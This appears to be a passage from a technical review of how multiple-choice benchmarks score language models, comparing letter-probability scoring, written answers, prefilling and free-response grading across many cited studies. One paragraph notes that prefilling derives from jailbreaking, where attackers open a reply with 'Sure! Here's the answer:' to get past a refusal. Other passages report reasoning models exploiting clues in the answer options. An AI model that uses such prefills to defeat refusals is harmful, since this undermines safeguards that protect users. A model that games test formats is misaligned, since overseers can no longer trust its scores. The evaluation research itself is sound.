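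When Verma compared written answers with letter scoring again, this time using a template for the letter scoring, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. He did not isolate the cause of the difference, which may be where each template leads the model to put its answer, how the tokenizer splits the letters, or the models' later training. Because the gap varies so much between models, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

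Berriche and colleagues compared the methods on eight open models. They used the 30,000 questions of RedSage-Bench, with the faulty stop removed, and the 100 computer security questions in MMLU. The columns marked "probability" show the results of ranking the answer choices by log-probability.

| Model | RedSage-Bench, probability | RedSage-Bench, written | MMLU security, probability | MMLU security, written |
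|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 49% | 36% |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 84.1% | 85.9% | 87% | 87% |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 83% | 66% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 74.4% | 78.2% | 80% | 80% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% |

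On RedSage-Bench, the median gap between the two scoring methods was 2.8 points and the largest was 40.9. Written answers scored higher for six of the eight models on that test, but for none on the MMLU questions. Qwen3.6 scored 26.7 points higher with written answers on RedSage-Bench and 23 points lower on MMLU. There were only 100 MMLU questions, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance, but a 23-point gap is too large for that.

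Such gaps can change which model looks best. Gemma 4 ranked first of the eight models on RedSage-Bench when scored by probability, but seventh when scored by written answer. Qwen3.6 moved from seventh to a tie for first.

### What lay behind the largest gaps

Gemma 4's low written score didn't reflect a lack of knowledge. It scored 2.1% when the whole reply had to match the right letter exactly and 45.7% when a pattern rule extracted the answer, so few replies consisted of a letter alone. Berriche and colleagues then generated new replies with standardised settings, including the model's own chat template and a longer limit, and had GPT-5.4 read them. Gemma 4's average over the five parts of the benchmark rose to 86.9%, almost exactly its score by probability. The new runs changed several settings at once, so they don't show which one mattered. On another benchmark, whose prompt asked for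 answers in the form "ANSWER: X", Gemma 4 copied the X instead of replacing it with a letter choice on 404 of 500 questions, so no extractor could have recovered an answer from those replies.

For Qwen3.6, the written score on RedSage-Bench seems the better guide, since it was 87.3% with the standardised settings. The score by probability was probably low because the model normally reasons before it answers, so a letter would be an unlikely first token, and the model would not yet have worked anything out. Berriche and colleagues did not test this explanation. On the MMLU questions, the written score was the misleading one, and it rose from 57% to 88% with the new settings.

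The most troubling case is GPT-OSS 20B, which scored close to 25% on RedSage-Bench both by probability and in writing, but averaged 84.7% with the standardised settings. A tester might well have taken the two low scores as confirmation that the model had almost no knowledge of the subject. Two methods that agree on a score near chance can both be wrong, particularly if they share a prompt that works badly for the model.

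### Comparing a model before and after a change

An error that lowers every score by the same amount does little harm when a tester compares two versions of one model. The trouble starts when the change to the model also changes the error. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, express this as

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{instrument}}$$

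where the last term is the change in the error of the measuring method. They studied quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, in eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

On 2,000 questions that asked SmolLM2 1.7B to choose between a correct and a made-up answer, the measured effect of 4-bit quantization depended on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy |
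|---|---|
| Cloze, average per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, plain sum | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 points |
| Letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

A researcher could have reported an improvement, no change or a serious loss, all from the same two versions of the model and the same questions.

Models' preferences for certain answer positions explain part of this. In the original order, the correct answer always came first. When scored by letter, the smallest model, SmolLM2 135M, got 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it. With cloze scoring, it got 47.6%. Quantizing the eight models to 4 bits significantly changed how often each chose the first option, with five choosing it more often and three less often.

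The position of the options explains only part of the disagreement between cloze and letter scoring. Abbas and colleagues used both methods to measure 64 changes in score across different models, precisions and sets of questions. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.10, but it could have reached about 0.77 if random noise were the only source of disagreement. Rotating the options through every position raised the correlation only to 0.13. Of the 18 changes that were significant under at least one method, ten had the same sign under both.

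These very small models are probably close to a worst case, since several of them could hardly use the lettered format. But the result is still relevant to unlearning studies, which also compare a model before and after a change, usually a more drastic one. A gap of two or three points is too small to explain the fall to near chance on the WMDP biology questions. A breakdown like the one in Verma's fourth set-up could explain it, but only if it affected the hazardous questions and not MMLU.

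## Why the top-scoring letter can differ from the answer the model writes

A chat model can open its reply in many ways, but letter scoring reflects only replies that open with an option letter. Those may be a tiny share of the replies the model would write, and the others may more often name a different option.

### Adding up the openings

If $o$ stands for the first token of the reply to a prompt $x$, the probability that the reply names option $X$ as its answer is

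$$P(\text{answer } X \mid x) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x)\, P(\text{answer } X \mid x, o)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first factor is the next-token probability, which is the only one letter scoring uses. The second is the chance that a reply starting with that token goes on to name $X$.

In the planet example, C (Mercury, the correct answer) scored highest of the four letters, but "The", "Sure" and "I" were all more probable. Suppose that 70% of replies opening with "The" and 60% of those opening with "Sure" name A (Venus). Only 10% of replies opening with "I" name A, since most of them express doubt and choose nothing. Suppose also that a reply that opens with a letter keeps that letter as its answer.

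| Opening | Probability | Chance that the reply names A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | 70% | 0.385 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 60% | 0.180 |
| I | 0.12 | 10% | 0.012 |
| A | 0.008 | 100% | 0.008 |
| B, C or D | 0.018 | 0% | 0 |
| all other tokens | 0.004 | unknown | at most 0.004 |

The model therefore writes Venus about 59% of the time, but letter scoring marks it correct because Mercury's letter scores highest. Replies that open with a letter can add at most 2.6 percentage points to any option's total, because the letters' combined probability is 0.026. If the model had favoured Mercury in sentences and Venus in letters, it would have told most users the right answer but been marked wrong.

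These figures describe sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding produces only one reply, which here would start with "The". That reply must match the top-scoring letter if the most probable first token is an option letter and the rest of the reply keeps to that answer. The two often match in other cases too, because what the model has learned may raise the probability of both the correct letter and sentences that give the correct answer. If the two answers were independent and each option came up equally often, they would differ on 75% of four-option questions.

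The top-scoring letter can also differ from the written answer when testers add up the probabilities of near-identical tokens, such as a letter with and without a space. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which one option has two token forms at 0.25 each and another has a single form at 0.40. The first option has the higher pooled score, 0.50, but greedy decoding would write the second because it has the most probable single token. Sampling would produce the first option more often, so pooling is the better guide to sampled replies.

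### Replies that do not start with the answer

The simplest cause is that a model may start its answer with a conversational phrase instead of an option letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was an option letter in eight chat models. On MMLU questions, this happened 85.9% of the time for Qwen 2 7B and 9.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. It never happened for Gemma 7B or Gemma 2 9B, which always began with "The", as in "The correct answer is".

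Reading the letter scores a little later in the reply does not solve the problem. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a different prompt, and Gemma 7B usually began its replies by repeating "Answer:". The Llama 2 models always began with a space. The researchers therefore also read the letter scores at the third token for Gemma and at the second for Llama 2. When they altered the questions, the letter choices from these later tokens were only slightly steadier than those from the first token, and still less steady than the written answers.

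A reply can also open with "A" as an ordinary word. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token matches option A, but the answer is C. Cappelletti and colleagues measured this indirectly, by counting how many different tokens followed an opening letter. They reasoned that a letter meant as an answer is usually followed by a full stop or the end of the reply. They divided the count by the share of replies that opened with a letter, which gave 4.38 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The result fell to 0.05 when they wrote the start of the reply for the model, but part of the fall came from the division itself, because the share had risen tenfold.

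Sometimes a model gives a letter as its answer and then chooses a different one as it keeps writing. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses to an instruction was better. They asked for exactly one character but let the models keep writing. Among Qwen3 4B's replies that opened with one response's label and whose final choice could be determined, 5.5% ended by preferring the other response. The figure was 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3 8B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

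Testers can cause the problem themselves if they ask for reasoning but read the letter scores before the model has written any. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which reads images as well as text, on 4,241 school science questions with two to five options. When they read the letter scores straight after the options, the model got 80.8% right. When they added "Let me think step by step." and read the scores immediately after that sentence, it got 45.5%. When they let it write out its reasoning, it got 75.2%, even though they marked 215 replies wrong because their program couldn't find an answer in them.

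The added sentence made the letters less probable and also changed their order. A came top on 94% of the questions, and still came top after the researchers shuffled the options. On one question, the correct option, C, had a probability of 0.904 without the sentence. With the sentence, A had a probability of 0.980, although the model's written reasoning still arrived at C. Rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 can't correct this error, because it doesn't change their order.

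The effect varied widely between tests. The added sentence lowered the same model's score from 82.5% to 28.5% on questions about diagrams, but raised it from 93.3% to 99.1% on a general test of image understanding. A shorter cue, "Reasoning:", lowered its science score by only 3.6 points.

### How often the two answers differ

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which letter scoring and the written reply give different answers. *My Answer is C* measured it in six chat models from 2023, using greedy decoding. On MMLU, the prompt told the model to select one option and give only a single letter. The researchers asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and used a trained classifier to identify the option each reply chose. They then averaged the mismatch rates.

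| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, letter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The mismatch rate is far larger than the gap in accuracy because most disagreements cancel out in the total scores or involve two wrong answers. Mixtral's top-scoring letter differed from its written answer on about one question in eleven, yet its two scores were within half a point of each other, so a tester who compared only total scores would miss nearly all of the mismatches. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two answers differed on more than half of the questions, which is over two thirds of the rate expected if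 the answers were unrelated.

Refusals account for some of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in "moral scenarios", one of MMLU's subjects, so its written score on that subject was zero. The letter scores did not show these refusals, because letter scoring counts the top-scoring option as the answer to each question and gives marks when it is right. Wang and colleagues found the same refusals in their follow-up and reported that the subject has 895 questions, about 6% of the whole test.

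When a model refuses to answer, letter scores may still be the better measure of what it knows, but they don't show what a user would receive. Unlearning can also make a model refuse, so tests of unlearned models can leave it unclear whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to give it.

Refusals were more common on opinion questions. *My Answer is C* also used 414 survey questions about public issues, with "Refused" among the options. Llama 2 7B Chat refused up to 51.4% of them, counting replies that chose "Refused" and replies that declined to answer. Its mismatch rate reached 66.2%, while the lowest rate in the Llama 2 family was 13.3%, for the 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the mismatches did not involve refusal.

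A stricter instruction reduced the mismatch on these questions for every model but one, while adding a sample question and answer usually increased it. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and the top-scoring letter for Llama 2 70B Chat was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no sample but told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample had mostly affected the first token. When the researchers changed the sample's last line to "Answer: A/B/C", both the top-scoring letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

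To test which of the two answers was more consistent, Wang and colleagues then shuffled the options of each MMLU question several times and calculated the entropy of the model's choices. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option text and 1 if its choices divide equally between two options.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy, letter scoring | Entropy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
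| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written answers were steadier than the letter choices for every model except Mistral, for which the two were equally steady. The pattern was similar when the researchers scrambled letters or swapped words in the questions. Adding three options, such as "I don't know", changed up to nearly 70% of the letter choices of the Llama 2 and Gemma models, but far fewer of their written answers. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the position of the right option affected the written answers less than the letter choices, even after the letter choices were adjusted with Zheng and colleagues' correction for letter preferences.

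Gemma 7B also had the largest accuracy gap, scoring 50.8% on its written answers and 30.2% on its top-scoring letters. A tester who saw only the lower figure might conclude that the model knew almost nothing.

A model can respond consistently without knowing the answer. Llama 2 7B Chat was perfectly consistent on moral scenarios because it always refused. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the instability in older letter scores came from the scoring method, and that users would have received more consistent answers than those scores implied.

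### Writing the start of the reply for the model

Output prefilling is a way to get the model to start with its answer. The tester places a phrase such as "The correct option is:" after the marker that opens the model's turn, so that the model continues as though it had already written those words. The program then reads the letter scores at the next position. Cappelletti and colleagues tested the method on 14 question sets, using the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". These are some of their MMLU results.

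| Model | Letter is the top token: before | After | Accuracy by letter: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 56.4% | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The gain for Gemma 2 9B is the most striking, since its letter score had been only nine points above chance. The model evidently had knowledge that its letter score under the original prompt didn't reflect. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of letters to the question worked nearly as well, raising its score to 70.2%. But the same instruction lowered Mistral Nemo 12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it slightly.

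Prefilling made some results worse. On questions about social situations, the share of Ministral 8B's first tokens that were letters fell from 94.3% to 71.5%. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a set of moral stories fell from 77.5% to 64.3%, though it averaged 70.4% over ten different opening phrases. For most models and tests, changing the phrase made little difference.

The researchers also compared prefilled letter scores with written answers, which other language models matched to an option. Accuracy was usually similar, but the letter scores were lower on a mathematics test and a set of harder science questions, where written reasoning probably helps. Two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions, as Mixtral's results showed, and the study does not report how often the prefilled letter differed from the written answer.

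In the sum over openings, prefilling gives one opening a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. If a chat model would normally open with "I can't help with that", the prefilled phrase rules out that refusal before the test begins. The technique comes from jailbreaking, where attackers begin the reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get past a refusal. A prefilled test can show what a model picks once it has begun to answer, which is useful for finding knowledge, but not how often the model would begin to answer when a user asks.

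Prefilling can also remove reasoning that the model would have used. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to write filler, such as a count up from 1, instead of reasoning before they answered. Opus 4.5 reasoned anyway in roughly 60% of its replies, and Opus 4.6 in roughly 90%. In one comparison on arithmetic problems, prefilling the start of the answer cut the share of replies with reasoning from 61.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy fell from 67.4% to 58.3%. The lower accuracy is the right measure of what a model can do without written reasoning, but it underestimates what the model would normally get right.

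### Models that follow instructions well

The mismatch may be limited to models that don't follow the instruction to answer with a letter. If a model reliably gives a letter when asked for one, its top-scoring letter is its written answer. Some evidence supports this. Mismatch fell sharply with size in the Llama 2 family, and the newer version of Mistral 7B did better than the older one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) scored yes-or-no questions by the letters A and B. On all 384 prompts, one of those letters was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so restricting the choice to the two letters did not change the top-scoring answer.

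*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful in any model that follows instructions reasonably well, even if the model would start its reply with "The answer is". It therefore uses letter scoring for MMLU and for the computer security questions in WMDP.

Some of the results above fit this view. Phi-4 scored 76.4% by letter, although a letter was its most probable first token on only 10.7% of the questions. The vision-language model in the study by Li, Qiu and Xu is an even clearer case, because without the request for reasoning it gave the letters a combined probability of about 20 billionths on the questions with images, yet the top letter was right 83.5% of the time. A low combined probability is therefore a reason to check the written replies, but it doesn't prove that the letter scores are worthless. The check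 matters because Gemma 2 9B also opened its replies conversationally, with "The", and its letter score was less than half its prefilled score.

A model's size or reputation is no guide to how often it will begin its answer with an allowed label, and neither is a rate measured with a different prompt. Villuri and colleagues had models judge pairs of responses, and measured how often a model would open with one of the two allowed labels in both orders of the pair. On technical questions, with reasoning mode switched off, the rate for Qwen3 was 66.3% at 1.7 billion parameters, 88.5% at 4 billion and 50.6% at 8 billion. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the largest model's rate to 67.6%, and it reached 100% on a set of simpler comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B opened with an allowed label on 99.8% of pairs, although it had opened with a letter on only 9.5% of the MMLU questions in the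 prefilling study.

The judges' letter scores were also misleading because they often reflected a response's position rather than its content, a problem barely visible in their accuracy. On the 924 pairs where a Qwen3 model would not have opened with a label both times, letter scoring chose the same position in both orders of the responses 89.7% of the time, almost always the first. The models did this on 47.5% of the pairs when they wrote their verdicts. Yet the two methods' accuracy differed by less than a point in seven of the ten set-ups, because the models did little better than guessing on these pairs under either method. The objection is therefore strongest when a tester has measured how often the model opens with a letter on the actual test prompts, which takes one run per question and no answer key.

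### Models that reason first

Even with better instruction-following, reasoning models can write an answer that differs from their top-scoring letter. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before the answer, so their first token is almost never an answer choice. DeepSeek's and Qwen3's reasoning models commonly begin with "Okay" or "Alright", according to *Mid-Think* (2026). *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) left such models out of an analysis of first tokens because their first token was always a word like "Okay", which gave no information about the model's view.

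The opening word can still influence what follows. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), models solving school mathematics problems wrote much longer reasoning on average when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced each model to start with a given word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that small changes to the opening could also switch a model between working straight through a problem and going back over its steps, with large effects on performance. The second factor in the sum over openings can therefore differ considerably between ordinary first words.

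Testers have to skip the reasoning to get a letter from a reasoning model immediately. One method is to insert an empty thinking section and read the first token after it, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did to sort replies by type. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to measure how much reasoning changes the answer. The researchers let four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B reason about four-option questions, then went back and read the most probable option before any reasoning and after each sentence of it.

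The top option never changed on 50% to 68% of the questions, depending on the model, which supports the view that an early reading often matches the final answer. It changed at least once on the other 32% to 50%, but the first and last readings differed on fewer questions than that, because the top option sometimes changed back. Problems with numerical answers depended far more on reasoning, and the answer stayed the same throughout on only 8% to 31% of them.

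Reasoning can also raise or lower accuracy. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' option scores before and after reasoning, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of questions, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy rose from 43.7% to 67.2%, while Seed-OSS 36B's fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, so no fixed adjustment could turn the scores before reasoning into the scores after it.

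The researchers then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. When the models had the complete reasoning, the model that wrote it explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, and the model that read it explained almost none. When they had only the first half, the reading model still explained 85% of the variation on the same set of questions. The complete reasoning often ended with an explicit conclusion, so the models may simply have adopted that answer.

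A tester can instead wait until the reasoning ends and read the letter scores at the point where the model gives its answer. These scores should nearly always match the written reply, but getting them takes as much computation as letting the model write, and they reveal little about how close the decision was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge which reasons first has already stated its decision in prose, so the verdict token only copies it. Another option can therefore have a negligible probability at that point even if the model considered it earlier.

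Testers often cannot read the scores at all. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, could obtain partial token scores for GPT-4o but none for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

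## Why picking from a list is easier than producing the answer

Even when a model writes "The answer is C" and C is also its top-scoring letter, it might answer differently if a user asked the same question without a list. The options contain information that can lead a model to the right choice. In free response, the model sees only the question, and a grader marks the answer it writes. Scores usually fall by more than the loss of lucky guesses can explain.

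### What the options give away

Suppose a test asks which whole number *x* satisfies *x*³ + *x* = 130, with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model could solve the equation, but it could also try each option until 5 gives 130. Or it could rule out 6, because 6³ is already 216, and 3, because it is far too small, then guess between 4 and 5. On factual questions, a model may recognise a name that it would not have produced itself.

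*Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) compared how well models pick and produce words for relatives. Hindi, for example, has separate words for a father's elder and younger brothers. The researchers asked models to write a birthday greeting or wedding invitation to a particular relative in Hindi, Tamil or Korean, and separately to pick the right word from four. GPT-OSS 120B picked correctly in 90.7% of 75 cases but wrote an accepted word in only 36.0% of its attempts at the same cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 77.9% and 24.2%.

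The ease of recognizing an answer doesn't explain the whole gap. Llama never used Korean script in its 162 Korean messages, so all of them failed, and the scoring program could reject valid words that were missing from its list. The wrong options were also easier to rule out because they were general kinship terms instead of close alternatives.

Models can often recognise that their own answers are poor. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can write as someone in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 might have. Models also had to choose between one of their own answers that had earned less than half marks and a genuine answer from the period. Reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71–84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Research from 2024 had found that models were better at generating text than at understanding it. Underwood and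 colleagues suggest that reasoning may have changed this, or that historical imitation is unusually easy to criticise.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, suggests that models sometimes choose whichever option seems least wrong. When that option is correct, the model gets the same mark as if it had known the answer.

### Answering without the question

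Chandak and colleagues tested how well a model could pick the right answer without seeing the question. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Test | Chance level | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

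MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. In one of its chemistry questions, nine options have the unit J/K and the right answer, 0, has no unit. In a biology question, the right option is much longer than the others. Other researchers had selected GoldenSwag, a subset of the older test HellaSwag, to reduce such problems. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and even higher on GoldenSwag.

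These results show that the clues exist, but a model that sees the question may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3 4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. WMDP also contains shortcut questions, where a model can pick the right option without the knowledge being tested.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and without training them for the task. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models by the strategies used. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, dismissed false statements, or guessed the missing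 question and answered that. The guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model got the right answer, compared with 9% when it got the wrong answer.

The researchers conclude that a model's success without seeing the question is not always a flaw in the test, because the model may be using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They treat the models' written reasoning as only soft evidence of how the models chose. Even when a model skilfully infers the answer from the options, its success overstates what it would tell a user who asks an ordinary question, because that user supplies no options.

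Better answer options can remove some clues to the correct one. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

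Some clues have nothing to do with what the options mean. *ABCD* includes a test in which the questions and options are random words and the right option is chosen at random. Several of the 13 models tested scored above 95% by using patterns in the test format.

### The correction for guessing

Testers often try to remove the benefit of having options with a simple formula. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. Solving for $k$ gives the correction for guessing:

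$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions turns an accuracy of 25% into 0 and 70% into 60%. Negative marking, which deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer, gives the same result. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested negative marking on 31 models that could also decline to answer, and found that it changed their ranking very little. GPT-5 models rarely declined, and if no model declines, the deduction rescales all the scores without changing their order. Awarding marks for each wrong option a model eliminated changed the ranking more.

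The formula removes only the benefit of blind guessing. Suppose a model can state the answer to 40% of the questions, and on the other 60% it can rule out two options and guess between the remaining two. Its accuracy is 40% + 30% = 70%, which the formula reduces to 60%, still 20 points above the share of answers it can state. If a model recognises every answer but can state none, it scores 100% before and after the correction.

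### Grading answers written without options

A free-response test needs a way to recognize a correct reply however it is worded. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model being tested sees only the question. A second model then receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, usually the text of the right option, and outputs 1 if the reply matches the reference or 0 if it doesn't. The reply must contain everything in the reference but can be more specific, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog". A numerical answer must be within 1% of the reference. Matching a reply to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

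The researchers first tried the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can check the answers exactly. They graded Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and compared the results with those of the exact check. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

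| Method | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the exact check gave different results, multiple choice marked the model correct on a problem that it got wrong without options. The true-or-false method gave almost the same total score as answer matching, about 50% compared with 52%, but its results often differed from the exact check on which problems the model had solved.

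The researchers then made free-response versions of MMLU-Pro and of GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Without their options, many questions make no sense and others have several correct answers. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers first used DeepSeek v3 to cut 12,000 questions to about 5,500, then drew 800 from those, balanced across subjects. Two researchers graded four models' answers to the questions from both sets, using web search and calculators, and marked whether each question was specific enough and had only one right answer. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both judged suitable.

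When DeepSeek and Llama models graded replies to these questions using a reference answer, they agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3 4B came close. Models grading without the reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong replies. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades even less.

Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model scored about 60%. If a model can state the answer to 60% of the questions, picking at random on the rest would add 10 points, so guessing could explain only about half of a 20-point fall.

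The ranking of 17 models also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, which the researchers suggest is because their developers had optimised them for chat. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. The rankings were nearly the same whichever of three models did the grading, so the choice of grader doesn't explain these changes.

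Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when given answer options. They often solved the question first, then started again or checked each option if their answer wasn't listed.

The method also has limits. Selecting suitable questions left fewer on law, history and psychology. Questions with several distinct answers need a reference answer for each. The study did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague replies or several answers at once.

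### Reasoning with the options in view

Models that reason before answering have more opportunity to use the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They compared replies to the question alone, the options alone, and both together. In a fourth format, the model reasoned about the question before it saw the options. In a fifth, "no other option is correct" replaced one of the options, sometimes the correct one.

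They measured how much a model gained from the options beyond random guessing. With $k$ options, their formula is equivalent to

$$E = A_{\text{MC}} - \left(A_{\text{FT}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{FT}}}{k}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{MC}}$ is accuracy with the options and $A_{\text{FT}}$ is accuracy in free text. A model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them would be expected to reach 70% by guessing on the questions it can't answer, so $E$ is 20 points.

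Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model still gained after allowing for guesses. Reasoning models generally gained more than others. When they were right with the options and wrong without them, they had chosen the option closest to their own answer only about 23% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a fixed program marked the free-text answers and could have rejected correct ones written in an unexpected form.

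The timing of the reasoning made a large difference. When models reasoned only before they saw the options, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to free-text performance. This test works best for models that can choose a letter without reasoning further, because a reasoning model starts reasoning again once it sees the options.

Adding "no other option is correct" as an answer choice made it harder to rely on elimination, because the right answer was no longer always in the list. When shown only the options, reasoning models had scored 12.6 points higher than other models, and the added choice cut that lead to 5.3 points.

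A common remedy is to add wrong options and make them more convincing, as MMLU-Pro does, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. Raman and colleagues compared how models scored on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when shown only the options, rescaling the scores so that 0% meant chance and 100% meant a perfect score. Most non-reasoning models did worse on MMLU-Pro but still scored about 5–10%, and two Mistral models did better on it. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained also did better on the harder test, with rescaled scores of 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

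The later conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it actually made.

### Comparisons on news and environmental science

The gap also appears in recent commercial systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots with web search about BBC stories published that day in six languages. To check the effect of the format, the study asked one day's questions both with five options and without any, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three language models graded each free response against the correct answer, and all three agreed on 94.7% of the responses.

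Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so correcting for guessing lowers the first figure only to 83.6%, which leaves a gap of about 13 points. The uncorrected gap varied from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. Suzgun and colleagues therefore describe multiple-choice accuracy as an upper bound.

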